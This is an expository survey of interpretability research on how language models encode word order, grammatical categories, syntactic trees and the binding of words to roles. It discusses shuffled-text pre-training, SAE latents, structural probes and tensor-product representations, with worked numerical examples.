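*Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (Sinha, Jia and colleagues, 2021) appeared to show that language models hardly needed word order during pre-training. The researchers trained two versions of RoBERTa, a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. One version learned from normal text and the other from sentences with the words in random order. Both were then fine-tuned on normal text for each benchmark. The version trained on shuffled sentences scored only 3.3 points lower on average. Even on PAWS, a test of whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing, it scored 89.7%, compared with 94.5% for the version trained on normal text.

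A version without position vectors, trained on normal text, did much worse, scoring 57.2% on PAWS. A masked model of this kind has no other information about word order. If two words in its input swap places, their activations swap places but otherwise stay the same, so the argument about sums applies to every layer. Most current language models differ in this respect because a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it.

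Sinha and colleagues concluded that the success of masked models came largely from word co-occurrence. But in their own tests, a model trained on shuffled text was much worse than the normal model at choosing between the singular and plural forms of a verb when another noun came between the verb and its subject. The normal model was right 91% of the time and the shuffled one 59%, where guessing gives 50%. This test used the models' own predictions, without a trained probe. A probe trained to detect grammatical structure showed a smaller gap, 80% against 69%. That probe also scored 74% on a model trained on words drawn at random by frequency, which could not have learned order or co-occurrence, so much of the probe's success must have come from its own training or from information about individual words.

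*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) found that the shuffled text kept some of its original order. The earlier study had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a long word stayed together in the right order. The model could learn from these pieces that neighbouring positions matter. Short sentences also often kept some of their original adjacent word pairs by chance.

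To measure how much word order the models had retained, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations of two words from a normal sentence to predict which word came first. With 2,000 training examples, it was right 81.5% of the time for the normal model, 66% for the model trained on shuffled text and 50.4% for the one without position vectors. The model trained on shuffled text had therefore encoded some word order, so it is a poor example of what a model can learn from co-occurrence alone.

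The choice of benchmarks also mattered. On ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension test whose designers had filtered out easy cues, the shuffled model scored 61 and the normal one 73.5. On Winograd schemas, which test whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, the scores were 63% and 73.5%. In the sentence "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", both names fit the context about equally well, so the model has to work out who explained the theory to whom. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) later tested the same models on word analogies, found only slight differences in either direction between normal and shuffled training, and noted that the proposed explanations had not been widely validated.

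### Order and grouping

Shuffling the words of a sentence changes their order and also separates words that belong together. Chai, Liang and Duan (2022) tested these two effects separately in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual Masked Language Models*. They pre-trained masked language models on English and one other language, and changed only the English text. In one condition they shuffled all the words in each sentence. In the other they kept each phrase together but shuffled the parts within it, so that "is a small village in India" might become "is in India village a small". Both kinds of shuffling reversed the order of about half of all word pairs.

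They then fine-tuned the models on the altered English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them in the other language. In a second test, the models had to find the translation of a sentence among up to 1,000 candidates. The results for Russian were as follows.

| English text | Inference, tested in English | Inference, tested in Russian | Finding Russian translations |
|---|---|---|---|
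| Unchanged | 83.9% | 73.9% | 78.1% |
| Shuffled within phrases | 81.4% | 71.3% | 49.4% |
| All words shuffled | 71.3% | 35.1% | 10.6% |

Guessing gives 33.3% on the inference task, so a model trained on fully shuffled English could still do the task fairly well in English but was close to guessing in Russian. Chai and colleagues conclude that the grouping of words, which they call composition, is the key to transfer between languages, and that the order of phrases and co-occurrence contribute little. The inference results support this, but shuffling within phrases lowered the translation score by 29 points, which is too large to call a limited effect.

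Shuffling within phrases can turn "cats chase dogs" into "dogs chase cats" by swapping the subject with the phrase "chase dogs" and then reversing the two words in that phrase. A model trained on text shuffled this way loses only about two points on inference, so either the task seldom depends on which noun does what, or the other words usually make that clear.

A count of words or latents in a sentence loses this grouping as well as the order. Keeping the order doesn't always restore the grouping. In "old men and women", "old" may describe only the men or both the men and the women.

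### Shuffling the input of a trained model

More recently, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) shuffled the input to already trained models instead of the training text. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, they studied units that respond mainly to one language or a few. These units were either neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, or SAE latents trained on those layers' activations. The main experiments used Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B.

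The researchers identified the units by entropy. For each unit, they measured the share of tokens in each language on which it was active, then rescaled these shares to add up to 1 and computed

entropy = −Σ p log p

A unit active on 40% of Hindi tokens, 5% of English tokens and 5% of Chinese tokens has rescaled shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and an entropy of about 0.64. A unit equally active on all three languages has an entropy of about 1.10. Units with low entropy count as associated with a language. The researchers selected these units once with normal text and once with the words of each sentence shuffled, then compared the two sets by Jaccard similarity.

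For languages with distinctive scripts, including Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and those written in Cyrillic, the similarity was often above 0.7. Two sets of equal size with a similarity of 0.7 share about 82% of their members. In Llama, the neurons had moderate to high overlap in all the languages, while the SAE latents had less for several languages in the Latin script. In Gemma, both the neurons and the latents were stable. By comparison, writing a language in Latin letters instead of its usual script typically reduced the overlap to below 0.3.

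These results are good evidence that the units respond much more to a language's script and vocabulary than to its word order, but not that the models or their SAEs ignore word order in general. To qualify, an SAE latent had to be active in at least 98% of the examples and on at least 10% of the tokens in some language. A latent for "dogs" directly after "chase" would be active too rarely to qualify, and one that marked the subject of a sentence in every language would have too high an entropy. The remaining units mark a text as being in a particular language, such as Hindi, and shuffling the words doesn't change which language the text is in.

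The overlap also doesn't depend on where in the sentence a unit is active. If shuffling moved a unit's activity from one word to another without changing how often it was active, the unit would stay in the set. The comparison is based on counts, so it can miss a change in order for the same reason that a sum does.

Verma and colleagues also disabled the neurons that appeared in both sets and, separately, those that appeared only with normal text. They then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. The table shows perplexity after the change divided by perplexity before it. Disabling the same number of random neurons gave ratios between about 0.95 and 1.06.

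| Language | Llama 3.2 1B, neurons in both sets | Llama 3.2 1B, normal text only | Llama 3 8B, neurons in both sets | Llama 3 8B, normal text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 2.79 | 1.08 | 4.35 | 0.86 |
| Chinese | 1.22 | 0.94 | 1.24 | 0.93 |
| English | 1.12 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| French | 1.12 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The study concludes that the neurons that survive shuffling are necessary for generating text, while order-sensitive neurons carry largely redundant information. The Hindi and Chinese results fit the claim about necessity, but in the larger model, disabling either set of neurons slightly improved the prediction of English and French. The claim about redundancy is also doubtful because the neurons in the "normal text only" set are those that stopped meeting the criteria for a language-associated neuron after shuffling, and these may not be the neurons that encode word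 order.

### Latents for single tokens and short phrases

Many SAE latents would be insensitive to shuffling because they respond to single tokens. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents in a widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small mostly rebuild common single tokens, and that almost 70% rebuild common pairs of tokens. In layer 8, 76% of the latents responded to at least one token with no other text before it. A minority responded to none of the 212,000 most common n-grams of up to six tokens, and these latents seemed to have more interesting meanings.

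They give two reasons. The first is that the last few tokens of a text largely determine its activation. When they cut a text down to its last three tokens, the activation was generally close to the original throughout the model. The second is that some n-grams are more than a million times as common as others, so an SAE trained to minimise its average error reduces that error most by reconstructing the common ones well.

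If every latent responded to one token regardless of context, the set of latents active in a sentence would be a list of its words, and a co-activation graph of whole sentences would only record which words occur together. Latents in real SAEs don't all work this way, and one that responds to a lone token may still depend on context. Dooms and Wilhelm used the single-token responses of such latents to predict which tokens would activate them. Their top prediction was right for 39% of these latents, and at least one prediction was right for 66%.

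Latents for longer n-grams keep some order. A latent for "dogs" directly after "chase" is active in only one of our two sentences, so the unordered set of active latents still distinguishes them. But such a latent tracks which words are adjacent, not who does what. A latent for "dogs chase" would be active in "cats near dogs chase mice", where the cats do the chasing, and inactive in "dogs often chase cats".

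To free latents for other purposes, Dooms and Wilhelm gave the SAE a lookup table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The rebuilt activation becomes

x̂ = W_d F(x) + b_d + t

where t is the table's vector for the current token. The latents then only have to represent what the context adds. The new SAEs matched the reconstruction of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active latents, and fewer than 5% of their latents responded to any single token. Several of the latents the researchers picked out as examples still follow local patterns, such as the colon in a time of day, numbers in phrases like "out of 10", or "to" and "and" with one token between them.

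GPT-2 Small is an old and very small model, so these percentages may not apply to current models. The lookup table also improved the SAEs in a preliminary test on a larger model, Pythia 1.4B, but the researchers had trained those SAEs on relatively little text.

### Latents that track position

Some latents respond to a token's position, regardless of which token it is. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found such latents among the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B, defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens. Using 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, they measured each activation along a latent's decoder direction and computed its rank correlation with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. They counted a latent as tracking position if the correlation was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

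Latents that track position within a sentence or paragraph were prominent before layer 10, and those that track position in the whole text occurred throughout the model. The paragraph latents did not react to artificially inserted line breaks, so they seem to follow real paragraph boundaries. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model needs positional information at every token, for example to judge when a sentence is likely to end. Dense latents in general also seem to reflect something in the activations. When the researchers removed the directions of one layer's dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on the result, it learned far fewer dense latents.

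The model therefore encodes position, and the SAE recovers at least some of it. This is weaker than having a general direction for "previous" or "next", which Opiełka and colleagues did not find in the models they tested. A co-activation method can also still lose word order. Suppose a latent has the value 1 on the first word of a sentence, 2 on the second and 3 on the third. In "cats chase dogs", its value is 1 on "cats" and 3 on "dogs", and in "dogs chase cats" these values are swapped. The sum is 6 in both sentences. The signature for "cats" is also the same in both, because the latent is active on every word and a signature ignores strengths. To recover the order, we have to record the latent's strength together with the word on the same token.

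Dense latents often come in pairs with opposite directions, so a signature might still separate early tokens from late ones. But some researchers remove dense latents before looking for groups. For example, Deng and colleagues' 1% limit would exclude all the position latents that Sun and colleagues found.

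## Grammatical categories and grammatical relations

A grammatical category is a property that a single word can have, such as being a noun or being plural. A grammatical relation holds between words, as when "cats" is the subject of "chase" in "cats chase dogs". A single direction suits a category because the model can add a plural direction to the activation for "dogs", and later layers can measure it there.

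A single latent captures a grammatical relation less easily than a grammatical category. In both "The dogs that the cat sees bark" and "The cat that the dogs see barks", each noun is the subject of some verb. A latent for "subject" would be active on "dogs" and "cat" in both sentences, so we couldn't use it to tell which animal barks. An SAE could have a latent for "dogs as the subject of bark", but covering every pairing of a thousand nouns with a thousand verbs would take a million latents. A model could instead encode the relation in how two tokens' activations compare, or use an attention head to copy information from one word to the other. An analysis of one token at a time can miss both of these, as well as other ways of binding words to roles.

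### Parts of speech

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, looked for parts of speech among the 131,072 latents of an SAE for a late layer of Llama 3 8B. They used an English corpus of about 252,000 tokens in which every word has one of 17 part-of-speech tags. For each tag, they trained a linear probe on the latents and ranked the latents by their weight in the probe. They then counted how many of the top latents they needed for 95% of the words with that tag to activate at least one of them.

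Going by their figures, there were about 4 latents for coordinating conjunctions such as "and", 34 for nouns and 81 for adjectives. Together, the 17 groups contained 498 different latents. A classifier using only these latents tagged 87% of words correctly, compared with 24% for one using random latents.

The SAE therefore has no single noun latent. The number of latents in a group is also a poor measure of how abstract the category is. Bondielli and colleagues point out that English has few coordinating conjunctions, so four latents that each respond to a particular word could cover them.

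The groups are not specific to their tags either. In simple test sentences such as "I saw the dog", they detected 94% of the tags they should have, but only 19% of their detections were correct. Some latents in the pronoun group were responding to the first token of the sentence rather than to pronouns. When the researchers put "1." in front of "I saw the cute cat", the activity of these latents moved from "I" to "1".

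Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe might predict it just by recognising the word. To check, the researchers used a control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. They gave each word a random tag, the same everywhere the word occurred, and trained the probe again. It scored 54% on the random tags and 88% on the real ones, so they concluded that word identity plays a minor role.

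This is doubtful because their probe on the model's input embeddings, which contain no information about context, also scored 88%. The control task measures how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, but real tags are not arbitrary, and similar words tend to have similar embeddings. Word identity could therefore account for the SAE probe's entire score. A probe on the original activations from the late layer reached 92%, so those activations seem to contain some information beyond word identity.

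### Number, gender and tense across languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use the same latents for a grammatical category in different languages. They compared Llama 3 8B, trained mostly on English, with Aya 23 8B, built for 23 languages. For each language and category, they trained a probe on a middle layer and estimated which SAE latents most affected the probe's output.

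The 32 most influential latents for a category overlapped by up to 50% across languages. One latent was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. When the researchers set every latent shared by at least two languages to zero, the probes' average performance in Llama fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 64%.

These results show that the *probes* rely on shared latents. The probes also take the sum of a sentence's activations as input, so they are poorly suited to identifying which word has the property.

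The translation experiments are better evidence about the model. The researchers altered a single latent while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and rarely affected the other categories. But they used the same probes to judge success, had to tune the strength of the change for each category and language, and sometimes got nonsensical text.

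Multilingual latents are also not always specific to one category. Pairs of grammatical values shared 13.9% of their multilingual latents on average, but "singular" and "masculine" shared 40.6%. Languages often mark these two together, as in the French pronoun "il", so some of the latents may mix them because they co-occur.

### Grammar in the variance spectrum

*Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) first tested whether Park and colleagues' causal inner product helps transfer concept directions between languages. It beat a simpler alignment in 50.3% of cases, while a version with randomly chosen axes did so in 51.0%. The paper then used the matrix that defines this inner product to study where different kinds of information lie. The matrix describes how a model's output vectors are spread out, and its eigenvectors can be ordered from the direction in which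 those vectors vary most to the one in which they vary least.

Across 17 models, directions for 27 concepts lay mostly in the low-variance part of this order. Counting from the high-variance end, covering half of a concept direction's squared length took 93% of the variance on average, compared with 76% for a random direction.

Acharya and colleagues trained one part-of-speech classifier on the top 10% of the eigenvectors and another on the bottom 10%, using 500 English sentences and 13 tags.

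| Model | Top 10% | Bottom 10% | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.4% | 50.6% | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.8% | 57.6% | +5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% | 62.5% | +1.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.4% | 60.7% | +1.7 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 56.0% | 53.6% | +2.4 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 57.2% | 55.5% | +1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 55.7% | 57.6% | −1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.2% | 58.6% | −1.4 |

In six of the eight models, classifiers scored higher with the high-variance directions than with the low-variance ones, but the differences are small. Classifiers that used every direction scored 78–86%, so neither set holds all the information. In the two Qwen 2.5 models, classifiers scored higher with the low-variance directions, whether they used 5%, 10% or 20% of the directions. The same was true of Qwen 3 4B on Chinese text, so the pattern depends on the language as well as the model.

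Sixteen of the 27 concepts were themselves grammatical, such as verb endings and noun forms, and their directions lay outside the high-variance part about as much as the semantic ones did. The title's contrast between concepts and syntax is therefore too simple. The "syntax" in the experiment consisted only of part-of-speech tags, so the results don't show where a model represents relations between words.

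### Measuring trees by distance

Linguists often describe the grammatical relations in a sentence as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In "The dogs that the cat sees bark", "cat" depends on "sees", "sees" depends on "dogs" and "dogs" depends on "bark". The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe, which looks for these distances in a model's activations. It learns a matrix B such that, for every pair of words i and j in a sentence,

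‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ tree distance between i and j

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the two words' activations. Training adjusts B to reduce the average gap between the two sides over sentences whose trees are known. The probe can then rebuild the tree of a new sentence by joining the words that lie closest together.

Suppose that after multiplying by B, "bark" is at (0, 0, 0), "dogs" at (1, 0, 0), "sees" at (1, 1, 0) and "cat" at (1, 1, 1).

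| Pair | Places apart in the sentence | Links apart in the tree | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs, bark | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| sees, bark | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| cat, bark | 2 | 3 | 3 |

"Dogs" is the farthest of these words from "bark" in the sentence but the closest in the tree. The squared distances match the tree exactly because each link is a step of length one at a right angle to the others, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. Ordinary distances could not match every tree. If a word has three dependents, each is one link from it and two links from the others, so the word would have to lie halfway between every pair of them, which is impossible.

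Hewitt and Manning found such a matrix for BERT and for ELMo, another early language model. The trees they recovered were much closer to the real ones than those from baselines whose word representations contained no information about context.

The probe finds the relation in the *difference* between two activations, so a list of the directions active on each word could miss it. But distance is symmetric, so it does not show which word depends on the other. Hewitt and Manning trained another probe to match ‖Bhᵢ‖² to a word's depth in the tree. In our example, the depths of "bark", "dogs", "sees" and "cat" are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which are also their squared distances from the origin.

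Distance and depth don't capture the type of relation, such as subject or object. In 2020, Ethan Chi, Hewitt and Manning applied the structural probe to a multilingual version of BERT and found that the vectors between linked words clustered largely by type of relation, even though the probe had not learned from type labels. In 2024, Pablo Diego-Simón and colleagues went further with the polar probe, which learns to use the distance between two words to tell whether they are linked. It also learns to use the direction from one word to the other to tell the type of link and which word depends on which, and it recovered both in several newer language models.

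Encoding the type of a relation this way can conflict with exact tree distances. "Dogs" and "cat" are both subjects, so the step from "bark" to "dogs" should be the same as the step from "sees" to "cat". If both steps are (1, 0, 0), "cat" moves to (2, 1, 0) and its squared distance from "bark" becomes 5, although the two words are three links apart. A model that used the same direction for every subject could therefore match the tree distances only approximately.

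### Syntax or lexical cues

A probe trained on parsed sentences may recover trees without relying on syntax. As with word order, the words alone are often enough to infer the answer. If a sentence contains "dog", "cat" and "barked", for example, "dog" is probably the subject of "barked". Articles nearly always attach to a nearby noun, so the probe can recover many more links by connecting each article to a noun close to it.

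Hewitt and Liang designed a control task for this case too. It randomly assigns each word a rule that attaches it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. If a probe learns these rules as well as it learns real trees, it may be succeeding on the real trees by memorising words. But as with parts of speech, a gap between the two scores doesn't rule out that the probe uses real lexical cues.

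Nonsense sentences test for lexical cues more directly. In 2021, Rowan Hall Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell replaced the content words of ordinary sentences with invented ones, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", but kept the grammar intact. They trained two kinds of probe on representations of normal sentences from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, then tested them on the nonsense. Both probes did worse with every model, one of the probes by an average of about 15 percentage points. They still beat the baselines in most cases, so they were probably using some syntax as well as the meanings of words. The drop may overstate how much the probes relied on meaning, because the models themselves may parse sentences with unfamiliar words less well.

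An artificial language can remove lexical cues. In *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small masked language models on sequences of seven meaningless tokens. Some sequences contained a class M token with the pattern BAA, and others contained a class N token with the pattern ABA. M tokens therefore appeared with A and B tokens as often as N tokens did. The researchers also balanced the data so that whether M appeared gave no information about whether N did.

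The main model had separated the vectors for the A and B classes after 4,000 training steps, and those for M and N after 39,200. A model trained for 1.5 million steps never separated M and N when both occurred with ABA. The first models had therefore learned a distinction that isn't in the token co-occurrence counts. This distinction was present in each token's vector before the first attention step, so a category encoded in a single token's vector can come from the structures in which the token occurs.

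Wang and colleagues conclude that the models treat a learned structure as a new unit and track what occurs around it. A simpler possibility is that the models learned counts of adjacent pairs, which would also separate M from N, because BAA contains two adjacent A tokens and ABA doesn't. The experiment therefore shows that the models learned something about order, but not necessarily anything like a tree.

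### Subject–verb agreement

None of these tests shows whether a model uses a relation when it generates text. Subject–verb agreement is a good test case because the verb's form depends on a noun that may be many words away. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, traced this dependence in Pythia 70M, a very small six-layer model.

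They used pairs of prompts such as "The dog that the woman sees" and "The dogs that the woman sees", and measured how strongly the model preferred singular forms across 367 verbs. They then replaced one latent's value in one prompt with its value in the other and calculated

strength = (edited score − original score) / (other prompt's score − original score)

For example, if the plural prompt scores −2 and the singular one scores 1, the gap is 3. An edit that raises the plural prompt's score to −0.5 closes 1.5 of that gap, so the strength is 1.5/3, or 0.5.

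Nearly all the noun latents found were high for plural nouns and low for singular ones. Plural nouns were split among several latents. One responded mostly to people and organisations, another to objects such as balloons and lamps, and a third to words connected with art and religion.

In Pythia, making a plural subject singular worked much better than the reverse, with strengths of 0.64 and 0.21 for the strongest latent on one set of prompts. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model tends to choose a singular verb by default, unless a plural noun suppresses that tendency.

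They extended the test to the input embeddings of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and again found mostly plural latents, with one dominant latent in each model. On the same kind of prompt, the strengths for Gemma's dominant latent were 0.56 toward singular and 0.26 toward plural. For Llama's, they were 0.46 and 0.69, so the asymmetry doesn't hold in every model.

Attention heads in Pythia copy the subject's grammatical number to the last token, where the model predicts the verb. They do this either directly or by first copying it to the token after the subject, such as "that". On the second route, a latent for a plural main subject becomes active throughout the relative clause.

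In prompts such as "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should agree with "minister", but one latent causes errors by pushing the model toward a plural verb. The latent is active on "minister" because "lawyers" is plural. Removing it from the last token made the model favour singular verbs more strongly. The label "plural" would be misleading, because the latent can be active on a singular noun and carries information about a different word.

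Steering alone could lead to another wrong label. One latent strongly promoted plural verbs when the researchers increased its strength at the end of prompts such as "The man that the dog sees". Without steering, however, its strength varied with the grammatical number of "dog", although the next verb has to agree with "man". The latent can affect agreement with the main subject, but the model doesn't use it for that purpose.

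These experiments explain what the attention heads copy, but not how they pick out the subject. An attention head computes a query vector for the current token and key vectors for that token and all earlier ones, and it copies most from the tokens whose keys have the largest dot products with the query. Solinsky and Pakhomov had expected to find a "subject" latent in both the query at the last token and the key at the subject.

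Researchers looked for the subject-verb relation in one important attention head, whose queries and keys they had decomposed with an SAE of 1,024 latents. Removing a latent from the query weakened the link between plural noun and plural verb by more than half for 11.0% of the latents, compared with 11.6% of random directions, so the SAE's directions were no better than random ones for finding the relation. The test covered only this head and removed one latent at a time. The head still copies the subject's grammatical number to the right place, so its queries and keys must contain information that identifies the subject, in a form that this SAE did not isolate.

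## How a model can record which word fills which role

To make a verb agree with its subject, a model has to record which noun is the subject. In cognitive science, "subject" is called a role, a noun that fills it, such as "dogs", is called a filler, and recording which filler has which role is called binding. How a network of simple units can do this is known as the binding problem, a question researchers first asked about the brain. The problem matters for concept directions because a sum of fixed directions records the fillers but not which roles they fill, just as it records words but not their order.

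In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued against neural networks as models of the mind on the grounds that thought is *systematic*. For example, anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". This is easy to explain if thoughts have parts, because the two thoughts have the same parts in different positions. But if a network had a separate unit for each whole thought, it could represent one of these thoughts without being able to represent the other, and systematicity would be a coincidence. A network could instead build its representations from parts, but Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that it would then only be implementing a system of symbols.

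Some replies propose a specific way for vectors to record roles. Wattenberg and Viégas survey these proposals and sort most of them into three classes, which use matrices, tensor products, or references from one token to another.

### A separate matrix for each slot

Let x be the vector for a sentence's subject and y the vector for its object. The sum x + y doesn't show which is which, but a model could instead store

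r = Ax + By

where A and B are two different fixed matrices. Suppose "cats" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and "dogs" is (0, 1, 0, 0). Let A leave a vector unchanged and let B move its first two numbers into the last two places. Then "cats chase dogs" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). To check whether dogs are the object, we measure r along B·dogs, which is (0, 0, 0, 1). The result is 1 for the first sentence and 0 for the second.

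The slots use separate entries here, but they don't have to. If A and B are random rotations of a space with thousands of dimensions, the transformed vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so both slots can share the whole space in superposition. This increases interference, because every slot adds another full set of directions.

Attention heads do something similar when they multiply information from earlier tokens by a fixed matrix and add the result to the current token. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that the match isn't exact. Transformers also contain non-linear steps, each head's matrix can carry only part of a vector, and different heads don't necessarily write in nearly perpendicular directions.

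Applying the matrices repeatedly can also record how words group together. Suppose a model represents any two-part phrase by M₁ times its left part plus M₂ times its right part. In "old men and women" (ignoring "and"), if "old" describes only the men, the grouping is [[old men] women] and "old" contributes M₁M₁·old. If it describes both, the grouping is [old [men women]] and "old" contributes M₁·old.

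### Tensor products

In 1987, Paul Smolensky proposed giving each role its own vector. The model binds a filler to a role by taking the outer product of their vectors, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the filler's i-th number times the role's j-th number. It then adds the matrices for all the filler-role pairs.

Let "cats" be (1, 0), "dogs" (0, 1), "subject" (1, 0) and "object" (0, 1). We can leave out "chase" because its role is the same in both sentences. Semicolons separate the rows of a matrix.

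| Sentence | Matrix for "cats" | Matrix for "dogs" | Sum of matrices | Sum of fillers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | [1 0; 0 0] | [0 0; 0 1] | [1 0; 0 1] | (1, 1) |
| Dogs chase cats | [0 1; 0 0] | [0 0; 1 0] | [0 1; 1 0] | (1, 1) |

The fillers have the same sum in both sentences, but the matrices don't. To find out which word is the subject, we multiply the summed matrix by the subject vector, which is called unbinding:

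[1 0; 0 1] · (1, 0) = (1, 0), which is "cats"

[0 1; 1 0] · (1, 0) = (0, 1), which is "dogs"

Unbinding with the role's own vector works here because the two role vectors are perpendicular. If "object" were (1, 1), "cats chase dogs" would become [1 0; 1 1], and multiplying by the subject vector (1, 0) would give (1, 1), a mixture of cats and dogs. To get "cats", (1, 0), we would have to multiply by (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the object vector. The unbinding vector and the role vector would then differ in the same way as the probe and representation vectors in the cat example. Exact unbinding is always possible if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

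A drawback of tensor products is their size. A filler and a role with 1,000 numbers each produce a matrix with a million entries, far more than a model's activation can hold. Most versions therefore compress the matrix. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, use the form

r = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where each f is a filler, each r with a number is its role, ⊗ is the outer product, and W and b turn the matrix into a vector of the right length.

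For a fixed role, W(f ⊗ r) is a linear function of the filler, so each role has its own matrix, as A and B did above. Conversely, if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, we can choose W to reproduce any set of role matrices. A test for tensor products will therefore also succeed on a model that has a separate matrix for each role.

### Identifiers shared between tokens

A model could also leave the two fillers on their own tokens and mark the tokens that belong together with the same tag. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt reported evidence for such a scheme in 2023. As Wattenberg and Viégas describe it, a matrix A_id reads the tag from an activation, and two tokens t₁ and t₂ are bound if

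A_id t₁ ≈ A_id t₂

In the sentence "The cat is black and the dog is white", "cat" and "black" might both have the tag (0.6, 0.8), while "dog" and "white" have (−0.8, 0.6). In another text about a black cat and a white dog, all the tags could be different, as long as the tokens that belong together still match. We can therefore interpret the tag on "cat" only by comparing it with the tags on other tokens, much as a structural probe compares two activations to find a grammatical link.

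A model could also use a pointer, which records the position of the token that holds the relevant information. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a study in which attention heads seem to use pointers to retrieve what has happened to an object mentioned earlier in a text.

### What binding does to a dictionary of latents

Wattenberg and Viégas work out what an SAE would learn from such activations. Their arguments use idealised models, and they call them conjectural.

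Suppose an activation is x + Ay, where x describes the current token and y describes the previous one. Both are sparse sums of features drawn from the same set of 1,000. If A is a random rotation, the direction Av is nearly perpendicular to v for every feature v. The activations then look like sparse sums of 2,000 unrelated features, so a good SAE would learn 2,000 latents, two for each concept. One would represent the concept in the current token, and the other, an echo feature, would represent it in the previous token. If the activation described a third token in the same way, each concept would have three latents, and an automatic labelling system might give all three the same label, such as "dogs".

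Tensor products can multiply the number of latents much further. With fixed roles such as "subject" and "object", 1,000 words produce only 2,000 word–role pairs. But if a model binds two descriptions directly to each other, every feature of one combines with every feature of the other:

(happy + cat) ⊗ (angry + dog) = happy ⊗ angry + happy ⊗ dog + cat ⊗ angry + cat ⊗ dog

A thousand features can form a million ordered pairs, and an SAE might need a latent for each. Many pairs would be too rare for it to learn. For example, "inspiring" and "architecture" may each be common enough to have a latent, while "inspiring architecture" is too rare. Real SAEs do contain oddly specific latents. Wattenberg and Viégas point to one SAE with a latent for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but apparently none for English prepositions in general. However,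 feature splitting could also produce this pattern.

Shared identifiers cause the opposite problem. If the tags vary arbitrarily from text to text, they don't form clusters that an SAE could turn into latents, and no single direction represents "belongs to the cat". A linear probe on one token's activation would also find no consistent pattern. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest training SAEs on the differences between tokens' activations, which might reveal relations that can't be seen in any one token's activation.

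### Echo features and steering

An example shows how echo features can make the best directions for predicting and steering a behaviour differ. Suppose a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's vector to each token:

new tᵢ = tᵢ + A tᵢ₋₁

Let v = (1, 0) be the direction for toxicity, and let Av = (0, 1). The first number in an activation then measures the toxicity of the current token, and the second measures that of the previous token. Suppose the later layers make the next word toxic in proportion to

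0.9 × (first number) + 0.1 × (second number)

A researcher now trains a probe on the last token of each prompt, which is always a harmless word such as "the". The first number is zero in every prompt, so the probe can only use the second. If the word before "the" is toxic in exactly the prompts that lead to more toxic text, the probe predicts the outcome perfectly with the direction (0, 1).

Steering along this direction works badly, because moving the activation by one unit changes the next word's toxicity by only 0.1. The best direction for steering is (0.9, 0.1), which is 84 degrees away. A probe trained on every token might find something close to (1, 1), so the choice of tokens also affects the direction the probe finds. An SAE could have latents for both v and Av, but both would look like toxicity latents. The researcher would have to experiment to find the best combination for steering.

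### Rebuilding activations from words and roles

McCoy and colleagues tested whether real networks bind fillers to roles by trying to replace their activations with tensor products. In their method, DISCOVER, the researcher must specify the fillers and roles in each input. The method then learns a vector for each filler and role, together with W and b, that bring the formula's result as close as possible to the network's activation. The researcher then replaces the activation with this result and checks whether the network's output is still correct.

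They started with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, the formula worked almost perfectly. The networks were right more than 99% of the time on average in eleven of the twelve combinations of task and network type, and 97.3% of the time in the twelfth. Giving every letter the same role, which ignores the order of the letters, worked poorly. But it worked fairly well for networks trained to sort the letters alphabetically, a task where the original order doesn't matter. The networks seem to use roles mainly when a task requires them.

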